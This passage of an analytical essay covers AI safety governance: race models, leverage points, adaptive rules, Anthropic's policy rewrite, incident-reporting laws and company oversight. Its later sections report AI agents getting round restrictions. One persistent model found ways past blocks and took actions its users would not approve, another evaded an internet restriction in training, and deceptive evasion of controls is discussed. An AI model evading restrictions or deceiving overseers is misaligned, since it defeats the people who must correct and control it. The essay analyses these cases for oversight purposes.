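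Players who won or tied for first place risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Participants often chose Unsafe even in the 90% group. Over an average race of nine rounds in that group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, compared with about 7 for two who always chose Unsafe.

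The data did not support either of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60% and 90%, and participants' general willingness to gamble did not predict what they chose. Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were a little more than twice as high when their rival had chosen it in the previous round. This association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, so part of it may come from pairs who settled into a shared habit.

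The title's claim about falling behind has less support. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe. This result was significant when the analysis accounted for participants' first choices (p = 0.048) but not otherwise (p = 0.113).

The experiment gives some support to one link in the loop, the effect of a rival's risk-taking on one's own. It cannot show that weaker competition would make people more careful, because every participant faced the same competition. The participants also had no boards, regulators or reputations to consider, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

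### When rivals share the danger

A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could ruin its competitors too, which gives them all a reason for restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when that reason is strong enough to hold them back. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more capable company's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

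A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is below 0.5, the companies race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety is stable. Above 1, restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not. Between the cutoffs, each company does best to race if it expects the other to race regardless, but restraint can last if each expects the other to hold back too. Both would earn more if they both held back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

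In this middle range, identical companies under identical rules can behave in opposite ways, so what they know about each other matters. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that develop models in secret and reveal them only on release. If *g* is 0.5, a company that races unseen for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Racing becomes more tempting as the period of secrecy grows, and at some levels of danger companies stop holding back once that period passes a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within each company could shorten it, which would change two items on Meadows's list, a delay and an information flow.

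Faster safety progress also helps. If danger is constant once capability is ahead of safety, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

The model has only two companies, and development costs them nothing. Safety knowledge advances at the same rate whatever they do, so they cannot choose to spend more on it. They also agree on how dangerous their position is, whereas real executives disagree. Executives who thought the danger was slight might race in conditions where the model predicts restraint, which is one way outlook could matter more than rules.

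### How much of the speed comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the competition loop. In its model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides what share of its computing to devote to making models more capable. A company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

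In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies reach their goal in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the same rule on research shares, it would take them 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan calculates how much a month of delay must improve safety before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

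Gan then removes these forces one at a time, which is the test for a dominant loop in step 2. Removing the contest before the other force closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second, when companies already count all the danger they create, closes only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other's effects, so no single figure measures the contest's share. An analyst who cuts links in a diagram of an AI company should expect the same difficulty and try cutting them in more than one order.

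In the model, the counterpart to hiring more reviewers is spending a larger share of computing on safety. If all three companies raised that share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, but they would also race faster, raising the share spent on research from 50% to 75%. The same safety effort under a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%.

One company slowing down alone reduces risk less than a common rule for all companies. If one company slows to the pace the rule would set, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop in risk is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

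These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies devote half their computing to capability research, then chooses the strength of the contest that produces this result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but gives no evidence that it is that strong in reality. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap instead of 91%. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest can reproduce the assumed race.

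The companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep to it, so they cannot later reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. In part of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such rewards and punishments sustain restraint. Gan's results on voluntary restraint may therefore be too pessimistic.

Gan's paper and Fudenberg and Koh's paper are theoretical, and the experiment used volunteers, so none of the three works measures the loop among real developers. OpenAI's pause of its largest planned training run in August 2026 shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay. Competition could plausibly threaten the release rule in the backlog example, but a company that wants to know how serious the threat is should check its own records. It could compare how often managers shortened a review or raised a limit in the weeks after a rival's release with how often they did so in other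 weeks.

A rule binding every developer would also meet resistance. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Gan points out that an agreement between competitors on how fast to develop raises questions under competition law. An analyst who recommends a common rule has to include these objections in step 4.

### How far to trust the ranking

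Meadows first jotted down her list during a meeting on world trade, drawing on decades of work by many modellers. She described it as a tentative work in progress and said it was not a recipe for finding leverage points. She called its order "slithery" because every item had exceptions that could move it up or down.

She also warned that the stronger a leverage point is, the more the system will resist changing it, so the ranking alone cannot determine where to intervene. A powerful measure that is unlikely to be adopted may be a worse use of effort than a weak one that managers will accept. In the backlog example, suppose a release rule would stop the backlog's growth of 10 findings a quarter but had a 10% chance of approval, while hiring would reduce that growth by 6 and had a 90% chance. The expected reduction is 1 finding a quarter for the rule and 5.4 for hiring. The company could also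 hire first and use the results to argue for the rule.

Sustainability researchers have used Meadows's list extensively. They usually call changes to numbers, stocks and feedback loops shallow, and changes to a system's design and purpose deep. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (2020), a review in the journal *Ecological Economics*, used a modified version of the list to classify the interventions examined in empirical studies of food and energy systems. It found that these studies rarely dealt with a system's rules, values and outlook. The studies' methods and framing of the problem partly determined which kinds of intervention they examined.

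That bias makes the result harder to interpret, because a subsidy is far easier to trial than a change in a nation's values. Shallow interventions could therefore dominate the literature even if governments and communities often tried deep ones. Counting interventions by type also doesn't show which type works better. The usual claim that deep interventions have more potential to transform a system is largely the assumption researchers use to sort them. A fair test would compare the results of deep and shallow changes in similar systems, but deep changes are rare, slow and difficult to isolate. Some food-systems researchers recommend combining deep and shallow interventions. The backlog example gives a reason to do this, since hiring and the release rule work better together than alone.

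Little work applies leverage points to AI. *Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) combines systems thinking with moral imagination, the capacity to envisage ethical possibilities beyond the usual measures of performance. It explains reinforcing and balancing loops clearly, and its example of a reinforcing loop is similar to Dobbe's case of crime-prediction software, in which skewed arrests become data for the next version. The paper names three leverage points: transparent data practices, a wider range of stakeholders, and regular audits with continuous monitoring.

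Tallam proposes disclosing data practices, conducting audits and involving stakeholders, but does not place these on Meadows's list of leverage points or work out which loop each would weaken. Disclosing data practices changes an information flow, and audits strengthen a balancing loop. Involving stakeholders could belong in several places, since it adds information if a company only listens to them but changes the structure of the system if they can block a release. Tallam also presents the three as ways to get large improvements with little disruption, whereas Meadows expected resistance to grow with leverage. The proposals may still be good, but without this analysis a reader can't tell why they should have more effect than other sensible reforms.

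Given such weak evidence, an analyst might reasonably drop the ranking. Meadows's list of twelve places is still useful as a checklist, because it can reveal that a set of measures is one-sided. For example, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They voluntarily committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. On Meadows's list, all four measures strengthen balancing loops or add information flows. None reduces the reward for being first or limits the speed of development, so in Gan's model the accord does not slow the race.

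## Making rules that change with what is learned

In the backlog example, a rival released a model and managers raised the limit on open safety findings from 50 to 80, weakening a useful rule. But the limit of 50 was only an estimate. If experience showed that most findings were trivial, a higher limit could be sensible, and if a few proved serious, the company should lower it. Companies and legislatures therefore need ways of revising rules in response to evidence more than to pressure.

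### A control loop around the rules

Adaptive governance means designing rules so that people can revise them in response to evidence about how well the rules are working and the state of the world. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, take the idea from climate and environmental policy. They want governance to respond continually to new information while preserving society's broader goals.

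This is a control loop in which the rules are the controlled process. The controller is whoever may revise them, and the feedback is evidence of whether they work. An analyst can assess any such arrangement with four questions:

1. What does someone measure?
2. Who reads the results, and can they change the rule?
3. What triggers a revision?
4. How long does a revision take?

The last question has a time budget, like the one for stopping an agent:

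time to measure + time to decide + time to comply < time until the old rule is inadequate

In a hypothetical case, a study takes six months, a committee takes two months to agree on a new rule, and developers have four months to comply. The rule then applies a year after the study began. If the ability it covers doubles every four months, that ability will have grown eightfold by then (2³ = 8). If the whole process took four months, the ability would only have doubled.

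Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to help find out whether its models make biological weapons easier to produce. The results remain ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

### Questioning the goal and the measure

People can revise a rule promptly and still have the wrong rule, so reflexive governance also examines the assumptions, goals and side effects of governing. Voß, Kemp and Bauknecht developed this idea for sustainable development in *Reflexive governance* (2006). They observe that governments spend much of their effort repairing the unintended consequences of earlier policies, which they call first-order reflexivity. Second-order reflexivity begins when people recognise this pattern and reconsider how they define problems, what they want and which options they have considered.

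The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a similar distinction. In single-loop learning, people correct their actions to meet a goal, and in double-loop learning they also question the goal and the assumptions behind it.

A capability threshold shows the difference. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model helps untrained volunteers complete 60% of a dangerous laboratory procedure. A new study finds that people who get through 40% can usually work out the rest, so the company lowers the threshold to 40%. This is adaptive governance because the company has changed the threshold but kept the assumption that a test of the model's abilities should decide when safeguards apply.

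A reflexive review would question that assumption. The test may be too imprecise to show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The staff who run it may know that a high score will delay a release. The danger may also depend on who can use the model and how quickly defenders respond. The company might then require safeguards by default until it has shown they are unnecessary, or require them when the model's use changes, such as when an agent is given access to more of the company's code. It might also conclude that the threshold is the best trigger available.

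Voß and colleagues want such reviews to include people with different views of the problem, even those with little capacity to argue their case in public. But the more people and considerations a review includes, the harder it is to reach a decision. They call this the efficacy paradox and suggest two ways of managing it. An organisation can consider many views for a time and then settle on one strategy, which it later revises. Or it can test several strategies side by side and compare their side effects. An AI developer could do the first by inviting outsiders to challenge its framework for two months each year, then fixing the rules until the next review. Governments already do something like the second when jurisdictions adopt different rules, but somebody has to compare the results.

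Voß and colleagues offer no method for finding the right balance, which they consider more of an art than a science. They also advise against judging reflexive governance by outcomes fixed in advance, because its goals are also under review. They would instead ask whether people with diverse views could take part as equals. This test is consistent with keeping goals open to review, but a company could pass it and still cause harm. Safety analysts should therefore also keep checking whether the losses that stakeholders have already agreed to prevent are occurring.

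### What existing laws and policies can learn

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes how to meet them. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The table applies the four questions to these laws and to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

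| Arrangement | Evidence | Readers | Trigger for revision | Time to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers' safety reports, records and incident reports | European and national authorities | No specified evidence | Two years from the Act to a major amendment; secondary rules can change separately |
| State laws | Incident reports; in California, also summaries of risk from internal use | State officials | Mainly the legislature's judgement | Usually as long as it takes to pass a new law |
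| Anthropic's policy | Model tests; risk reports every three to six months | Executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's judgement | Four to six weeks between small revisions in 2026; about a year for the February rewrite |

Kolt and colleagues point out that the EU has not specified what it would need to learn before adding a system to the Act's high-risk list or removing one. They expected the Act itself to be hard to amend and most changes to come through secondary rules, technical standards and the code. But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had entered into force. The law postponed duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. European legislators can evidently loosen some rules and tighten others within two years.

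They also criticise the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harms. In a system of many connected parts, the worst harms may be those nobody foresaw. Changing a number in the Act would not solve this, because the problem is which harms the Act requires people to look for.

The American state laws have a more immediate problem with feedback. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the three laws required OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. All three laws define a critical safety incident by the same four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

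Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met every condition. Public reports did not establish whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing, and the link to a future catastrophe was uncertain. Under the definition, a developer must answer such questions before it has to report, although officials need the report to help answer them. If a state received no reports, officials would not know whether nothing had happened or the state's definition had excluded what had happened. Even when the laws apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary.

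They propose basing reporting on how much an event would change the public's understanding of risk, and letting an agency adjust the definition as knowledge improves. The agency could add new types of event and drop others once experts understood them well. SB 53 already has a partial mechanism for revision. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but changing them still requires the legislature to act.

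New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026, so it has yet to be tested. In Illinois, audits could give officials facts that a developer had not chosen to report. But an audit improves the rules only if its findings reach someone who can change them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of AI. Federal agencies, which would lead on threats to national security, might therefore never see the evidence.

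Company frameworks can change much faster. According to GovAI, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But each company sets its own rules, gathers most of the evidence and decides when to revise. The result can be difficult to judge, as it has been in Anthropic's case.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to higher levels of capability and included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

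The company kept its existing safeguards. It moved some of the more demanding ones, such as protecting its models from theft by state-level attackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it does not treat as binding.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but it cannot show that the risk is high either. Second, governments have acted slowly. Third, some safeguards at the higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

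Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model to be over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. If he is right, the rule was distorting the feedback it relied on. Reflexive governance calls for questioning such a rule.

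Critics see the change differently. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. He sees the company as abandoning an experiment in voluntary self-government. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic staff never described the old policy as depending on what other companies did.

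The old text supports both sides to some extent. As GovAI explains, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second broadened this exception to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The commitments were therefore conditional, but the condition was in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

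The two sides also disagree about what the pledge achieved. Karnofsky doubts that any leading company would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 is a weak counterexample, because it lasted weeks and Karnofsky was writing about significant slowdowns. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and thinks this came mostly from a public goal that leaders supported. If so, the Roadmap could work as well as the pledge did. But Anthropic had both the goal and the pledge, so it is unclear from its experience which one motivated the staff.

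Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* reports that Chris Painter of METR likes the new transparency but worries about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which Anthropic's judgement of acceptable risk could drift without a clear limit.

### Telling learning from drift

Managers can describe almost any relaxation of a rule as a lesson learned, so outsiders need tests that do not depend on managers' sincerity. Three useful tests are whether the company states its evidence, whether someone independent of commercial pressure makes the decision, and whether tightening the rule is as easy as loosening it.

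Anthropic's rewrite does fairly well on evidence. The company published what had worked, what had not and why, and Karnofsky volunteered criticism of work he had been involved in. But GovAI found no explanation for removing radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's categories. Outsiders also cannot check the evidence about pressure on risk assessment, because it comes from inside the company.

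The timing of the rewrite makes its motive harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold and kept only a more demanding one. This is consistent with the company having learned that the threshold was too subjective, and also with it wanting to avoid an obligation it was about to incur. In the company's favour, it had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its more capable models, and it published one on 10 February. Karnofsky had also been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, and he argues that waiting until the last moment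 would have looked worse.

The rewrite does poorly on independence. The chief executive and the board approved it unanimously, according to a *TIME* report relayed by Slashdot. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* records that, since 2023, the board has had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. Consultation is weaker than a veto, though the trust's power to elect directors gives it some influence over these decisions. An independent body might also have approved the rewrite, and its approval would have been better evidence that the reasons were sound.

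For the third test, an analyst can go through the policy's public history and mark the direction of each change.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Interval between rounds of model tests extended from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the security standard | Looser |
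| February 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular risk reports introduced, covering some internal models | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Trust given power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |

Some revisions have loosened the company's rules and others have tightened them, which is evidence against a simple drift towards weaker rules. But in 2026 the company mostly loosened what it must do before going ahead and tightened what it must disclose, which helps outsiders object to a release but does not stop it.

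The two earlier relaxations show why the stated reasons matter. Anthropic extended the testing interval after finishing one round three days late, and said that the extra days had improved the tests. That reason would justify a short extension better than doubling the interval. Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the same month it first took effect, which looks suspicious, but Karnofsky thinks that stopping technically sophisticated employees from stealing a model would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. A standard that nobody can meet also has drawbacks, because staff may follow its wording while neglecting its purpose.

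Rules that are as easy to tighten as to loosen need not be tightened and loosened equally often. As models become more capable, most new evidence should probably favour stricter rules, so an equal number of changes in each direction could be a sign of drift. Comparing the procedures for each kind of change is more informative than counting the changes. If an engineer can obtain an exception in a day but a safety team needs a committee's approval to withdraw it, the rule will tend to loosen regardless of the evidence. A lack of authority to restrict a model already in use has the same effect.

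A policy's default, which applies when nobody acts, also matters. As GovAI points out, Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards, which the company could relax if rivals fell short. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has also promised to try to match a rival's more effective measures at comparable cost. If every company adopted this approach and none had a clear lead, each could wait for another to strengthen its safeguards first. This is the situation in Fudenberg and Koh's model where restraint depends on what each company expects of the others.

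Later events could help show whether the rewrite reflected learning. If fear of a compulsory pause had been distorting Anthropic's risk assessments, the company should now be more willing to report uncomfortable conclusions. Outside reviewers could test this by judging the same evidence before reading its conclusion, then comparing the two. The Roadmap offers weaker evidence so far. By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report. It then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones, which will be a better test of whether voluntary targets make staff do difficult things.

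### Acting before the evidence is complete

Waiting for conclusive evidence can be a mistake. Kolt and colleagues draw on complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts. In such systems, a small fault can spread from one network to another. For example, a power cut can disable the internet, which then causes further power cuts. Many products now depend on a few AI models, so a flaw in one model could appear at once in every product that depends on it.

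The case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing borders, for example, helps most early in a pandemic, when the least is known, and does little once the disease is everywhere. The harm from waiting often compounds, while the burden of extra precautions often grows only linearly. Regulators should therefore sometimes act on partial results, such as interim findings from experts who are trying to make a model misbehave.

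A made-up example shows when this argument holds. A flaw affects 10 connected systems, the number doubles every week, and each system costs 1 unit to repair. If regulators act at once, repairs cost 10 units. If they wait six weeks for full test results, 640 systems need repair (10 × 2⁶), which costs 630 units more. Restricting the model as a precaution costs 20 units per warning, so even if only one warning in 20 is genuine, acting on all 20 costs 400 units and saves 630.

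If the flaw doubles only every three weeks, it reaches 40 systems in the same period. Acting on every warning would still cost 400 units but save only 30. The decision therefore depends on how quickly failures spread, which is why Kolt and colleagues tell regulators to look at how closely an AI system is connected to others. They argue largely by analogy and do not measure this speed for AI. They also leave it to later work to turn the principle into thresholds for particular settings.

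Kolt and colleagues also defend rules that do not specify in advance what evidence would change them, because nobody can anticipate every contingency. Such rules are compatible with requiring a company to state its evidence. The people who revise a rule can remain free to respond to surprises, provided that they publish their reasons when they do.

### Unpredictability, capture and delay

Rules that keep changing are hard to plan around. A developer may spend months building a safeguard and then find that regulators want a different one, and customers may not know what protection they can rely on. Governments can reduce this uncertainty by fixing when and how rules are revised, even though their content may change. Never changing the rules would have drawbacks too. Karnofsky argues that binding commitments can tie a company to measures that later turn out to do little for safety, and that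 this happens easily in a field that changes as fast as AI.

A more serious worry is that the most powerful participants will control the revisions. Voß and colleagues acknowledge that reflexive governance includes opportunism and power struggles. They reply that even self-interested opponents have to answer one another's arguments in public, so the resulting strategy reflects more considerations than any of them would have included alone. This argument is strongest when opponents can see the same facts. In AI, the developer holds most of the evidence, and critics cannot rebut unpublished test results. Adaptive rules therefore cannot work without openness about who benefits, outside access to data and an independent decision-maker.

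Adaptive rules may also change more slowly than the technology. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies narrow powers to update reporting rules, so that each update would not require a new law. Kolt and colleagues suggest automating some oversight, despite automation's shortcomings, because people cannot review everything by hand. Some rules, like the release rule in the backlog example, adjust to new conditions without revision.

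In urgent cases, a regulator or company could make temporary changes that lapse after 90 days unless someone renews them and publishes the reasons. Exceptions and relaxations should lapse on the same terms as new restrictions, because if only the restrictions lapsed, the rules would loosen whenever nobody acted.

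## What stands in the way inside AI companies

To use any of these methods, or to keep rules up to date, a company needs people with the time to analyse it and the authority to act on what they find. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people in the machine-learning industry about how they managed social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to STPA and FMEA. The researchers concluded that both methods could bring structure to disjointed and inconsistent processes, but expected them to be hard to fit into such a fast-paced industry. First reactions are weaker evidence than experience of using a method, and the interviews predate agents that work alone for hours. But the 2026 record shows the same difficulty with pace, and several others.

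### Seeing how people actually work

An outsider analysing an AI company relies mostly on the company's own descriptions of its work, which can omit details the analysis needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's controls from training to release. Before a model advances to the next stage, OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient, and these decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. To draw the control structure, an analyst would need to know when that review is compulsory, who requests it, and how often the group has disagreed.

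When Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their generic developer, lack of information hindered them less than they had feared. But only developers have the operational records that would show whether the hazards occur in practice, and regulators generally don't require companies to disclose those records. An analyst inside a company could follow the same procedures and replace the assumptions with real data.

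Besides the two-tier disclosure that Carlucci and colleagues propose, the main recent proposal is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026. According to 卜's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, auditors would get enough access to check whether the safety argument for a training run is valid. OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of its agents' activity, including activity during internal use. Otherwise, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An auditor could therefore examine a training run closely and still know little about how staff supervise the finished agent.

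### Analyses that take longer than a release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz argues that the release cycle has become too fast. But Google spends weeks of engineer time on each STPA analysis, and Rismani and colleagues met monthly for eight months with the researchers behind the insulin system they studied. If a company released a model every month, a study as long as the insulin one would describe a model the company had already replaced several times.

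Much of an analysis can remain valid when a new model is released, because much of the control structure changes more slowly than the model. For example, a new version of an agent does not change who may stop it at night or who receives test results. Suppose an analysis contains 250 loss scenarios and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to recheck each. Rechecking them all takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks. If only 50 depend on the agent's speed or abilities, rechecking those takes about 17 hours. To identify those 50, analysts must record the assumptions behind each scenario when they first write it. Rechecking existing scenarios also doesn't reveal new ones that no earlier model could have caused.

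A company can also slow down. OpenAI said in November that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and stricter evidence requirements had slowed its releases. In August it paused some training for two weeks and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round a restriction on internet access. Two weeks is long enough to repair known weaknesses, but probably too short to analyse a whole organisation for unknown ones. Longer pauses would give rivals more of an advantage. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

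### Abilities that staff discover in use

Every control structure depends on assumptions about how the controlled process behaves. AI developers may learn what a model can do only by using it, whereas an engineer usually knows what a valve can do before installing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long tasks and put into limited internal use. When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way round, where earlier models had stopped and reported back. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but added up to something its users would not have approved.

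OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. An analyst who had studied the earlier models could reasonably have assumed that an agent stops when something blocks it. The unsafe control actions and loss scenarios the analyst identified might have followed correctly from that assumption and still have been wrong for the new model.

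One remedy is to write down such assumptions and give each a test and a warning sign. The entries below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Test before use | Warning sign during use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops when it meets a restriction | Block a harmless task and count the attempts that follow | Repeated attempts after a refusal |
| The agent's reports match its actions | Compare a sample of reports with the logs | An action that the report leaves out |
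| Agents on separate tasks do not communicate | Look for any place where two agents can both write | Files or messages that no person requested |
| The agent behaves the same in tests and in ordinary work | Repeat tests under conditions that resemble real work | Behaviour in use that no test predicted |

Someone must also be responsible for reopening the analysis when a warning sign appears. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a new problem that could invalidate the safety argument for a training run would trigger a plan to pause all related runs. In August, while its largest planned run was on hold, the company used smaller runs to learn how its models behaved.

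New tests based on past failures mainly protect against similar failures. OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the persistent model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be of low severity. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly, and it accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

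### Ranking findings without reliable numbers

Safety engineers often rank findings by likelihood and potential harm. Carlucci and colleagues point out that analysts studying the misuse of AI in cyberattacks can divide an attack into standard steps and estimate the probability of each from decades of data. Loss of control has no established list of steps, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the probabilities.

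A company's record of operating without a catastrophe is weak evidence that its risk is low. A company with a 26% chance of a catastrophe each year would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten such years cannot confidently rule out an annual risk of nearly 26%. The record is even weaker evidence if the company's models change every few months.

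Severity is easier to define than likelihood. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Analysts can use such a definition to decide which scenarios need attention, but not to rank the scenarios that meet it.

Rough ranges are sometimes enough to decide which flaw to fix first. Suppose one flaw has a 1% to 10% chance per year of causing a loss of 100 units, and another has a 20% to 50% chance per year of causing a loss of 10 units. The expected yearly losses are 1 to 10 units and 2 to 5 units, so the analyst can't tell which flaw is worse. But if the first flaw takes one day to fix and the second takes 30, fixing the first prevents at least 1 unit of expected yearly loss per day of work, while fixing the second prevents at most 0.17. The company should start with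 the first flaw, wherever the true figures lie within these ranges.

This works only if someone can justify the ranges, which probably requires the developer's own records. The company could also publish which findings it postponed and why, so that outsiders could challenge the ranking without seeing the confidential data.

### Who has the skills and the authority

A lack of safety engineers is probably easier to fix than safety staff's lack of authority. The students at Stuttgart produced useful lists of requirements after only two hours of training in STPA. An AI company could bring in an experienced safety engineer to lead its first analysis and teach its own staff, who know the models better. To strengthen the authority of safety staff, Kroll and colleagues recommend dedicated high-level posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who persistently look for faults.

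A dispute about OpenAI's Preparedness team shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish who has this authority. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a statement that also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's outlet published the denial on 18 August.

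In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate subjects. According to OpenAI, the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The important question for a hazard analysis is whether anyone sees how the dangers combine. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had a complete overview. On OpenAI's description, Jain could have one if her research leaders report findings that involve more than one subject. An analyst would ask to see an example of such a report.

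ETV Bharat also relays a *Financial Times* report that three senior people, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. A successor may not know about earlier alerts or why a rule exists, and so may start with a poorer process model. The departures do not show that anyone had overruled the people who left.

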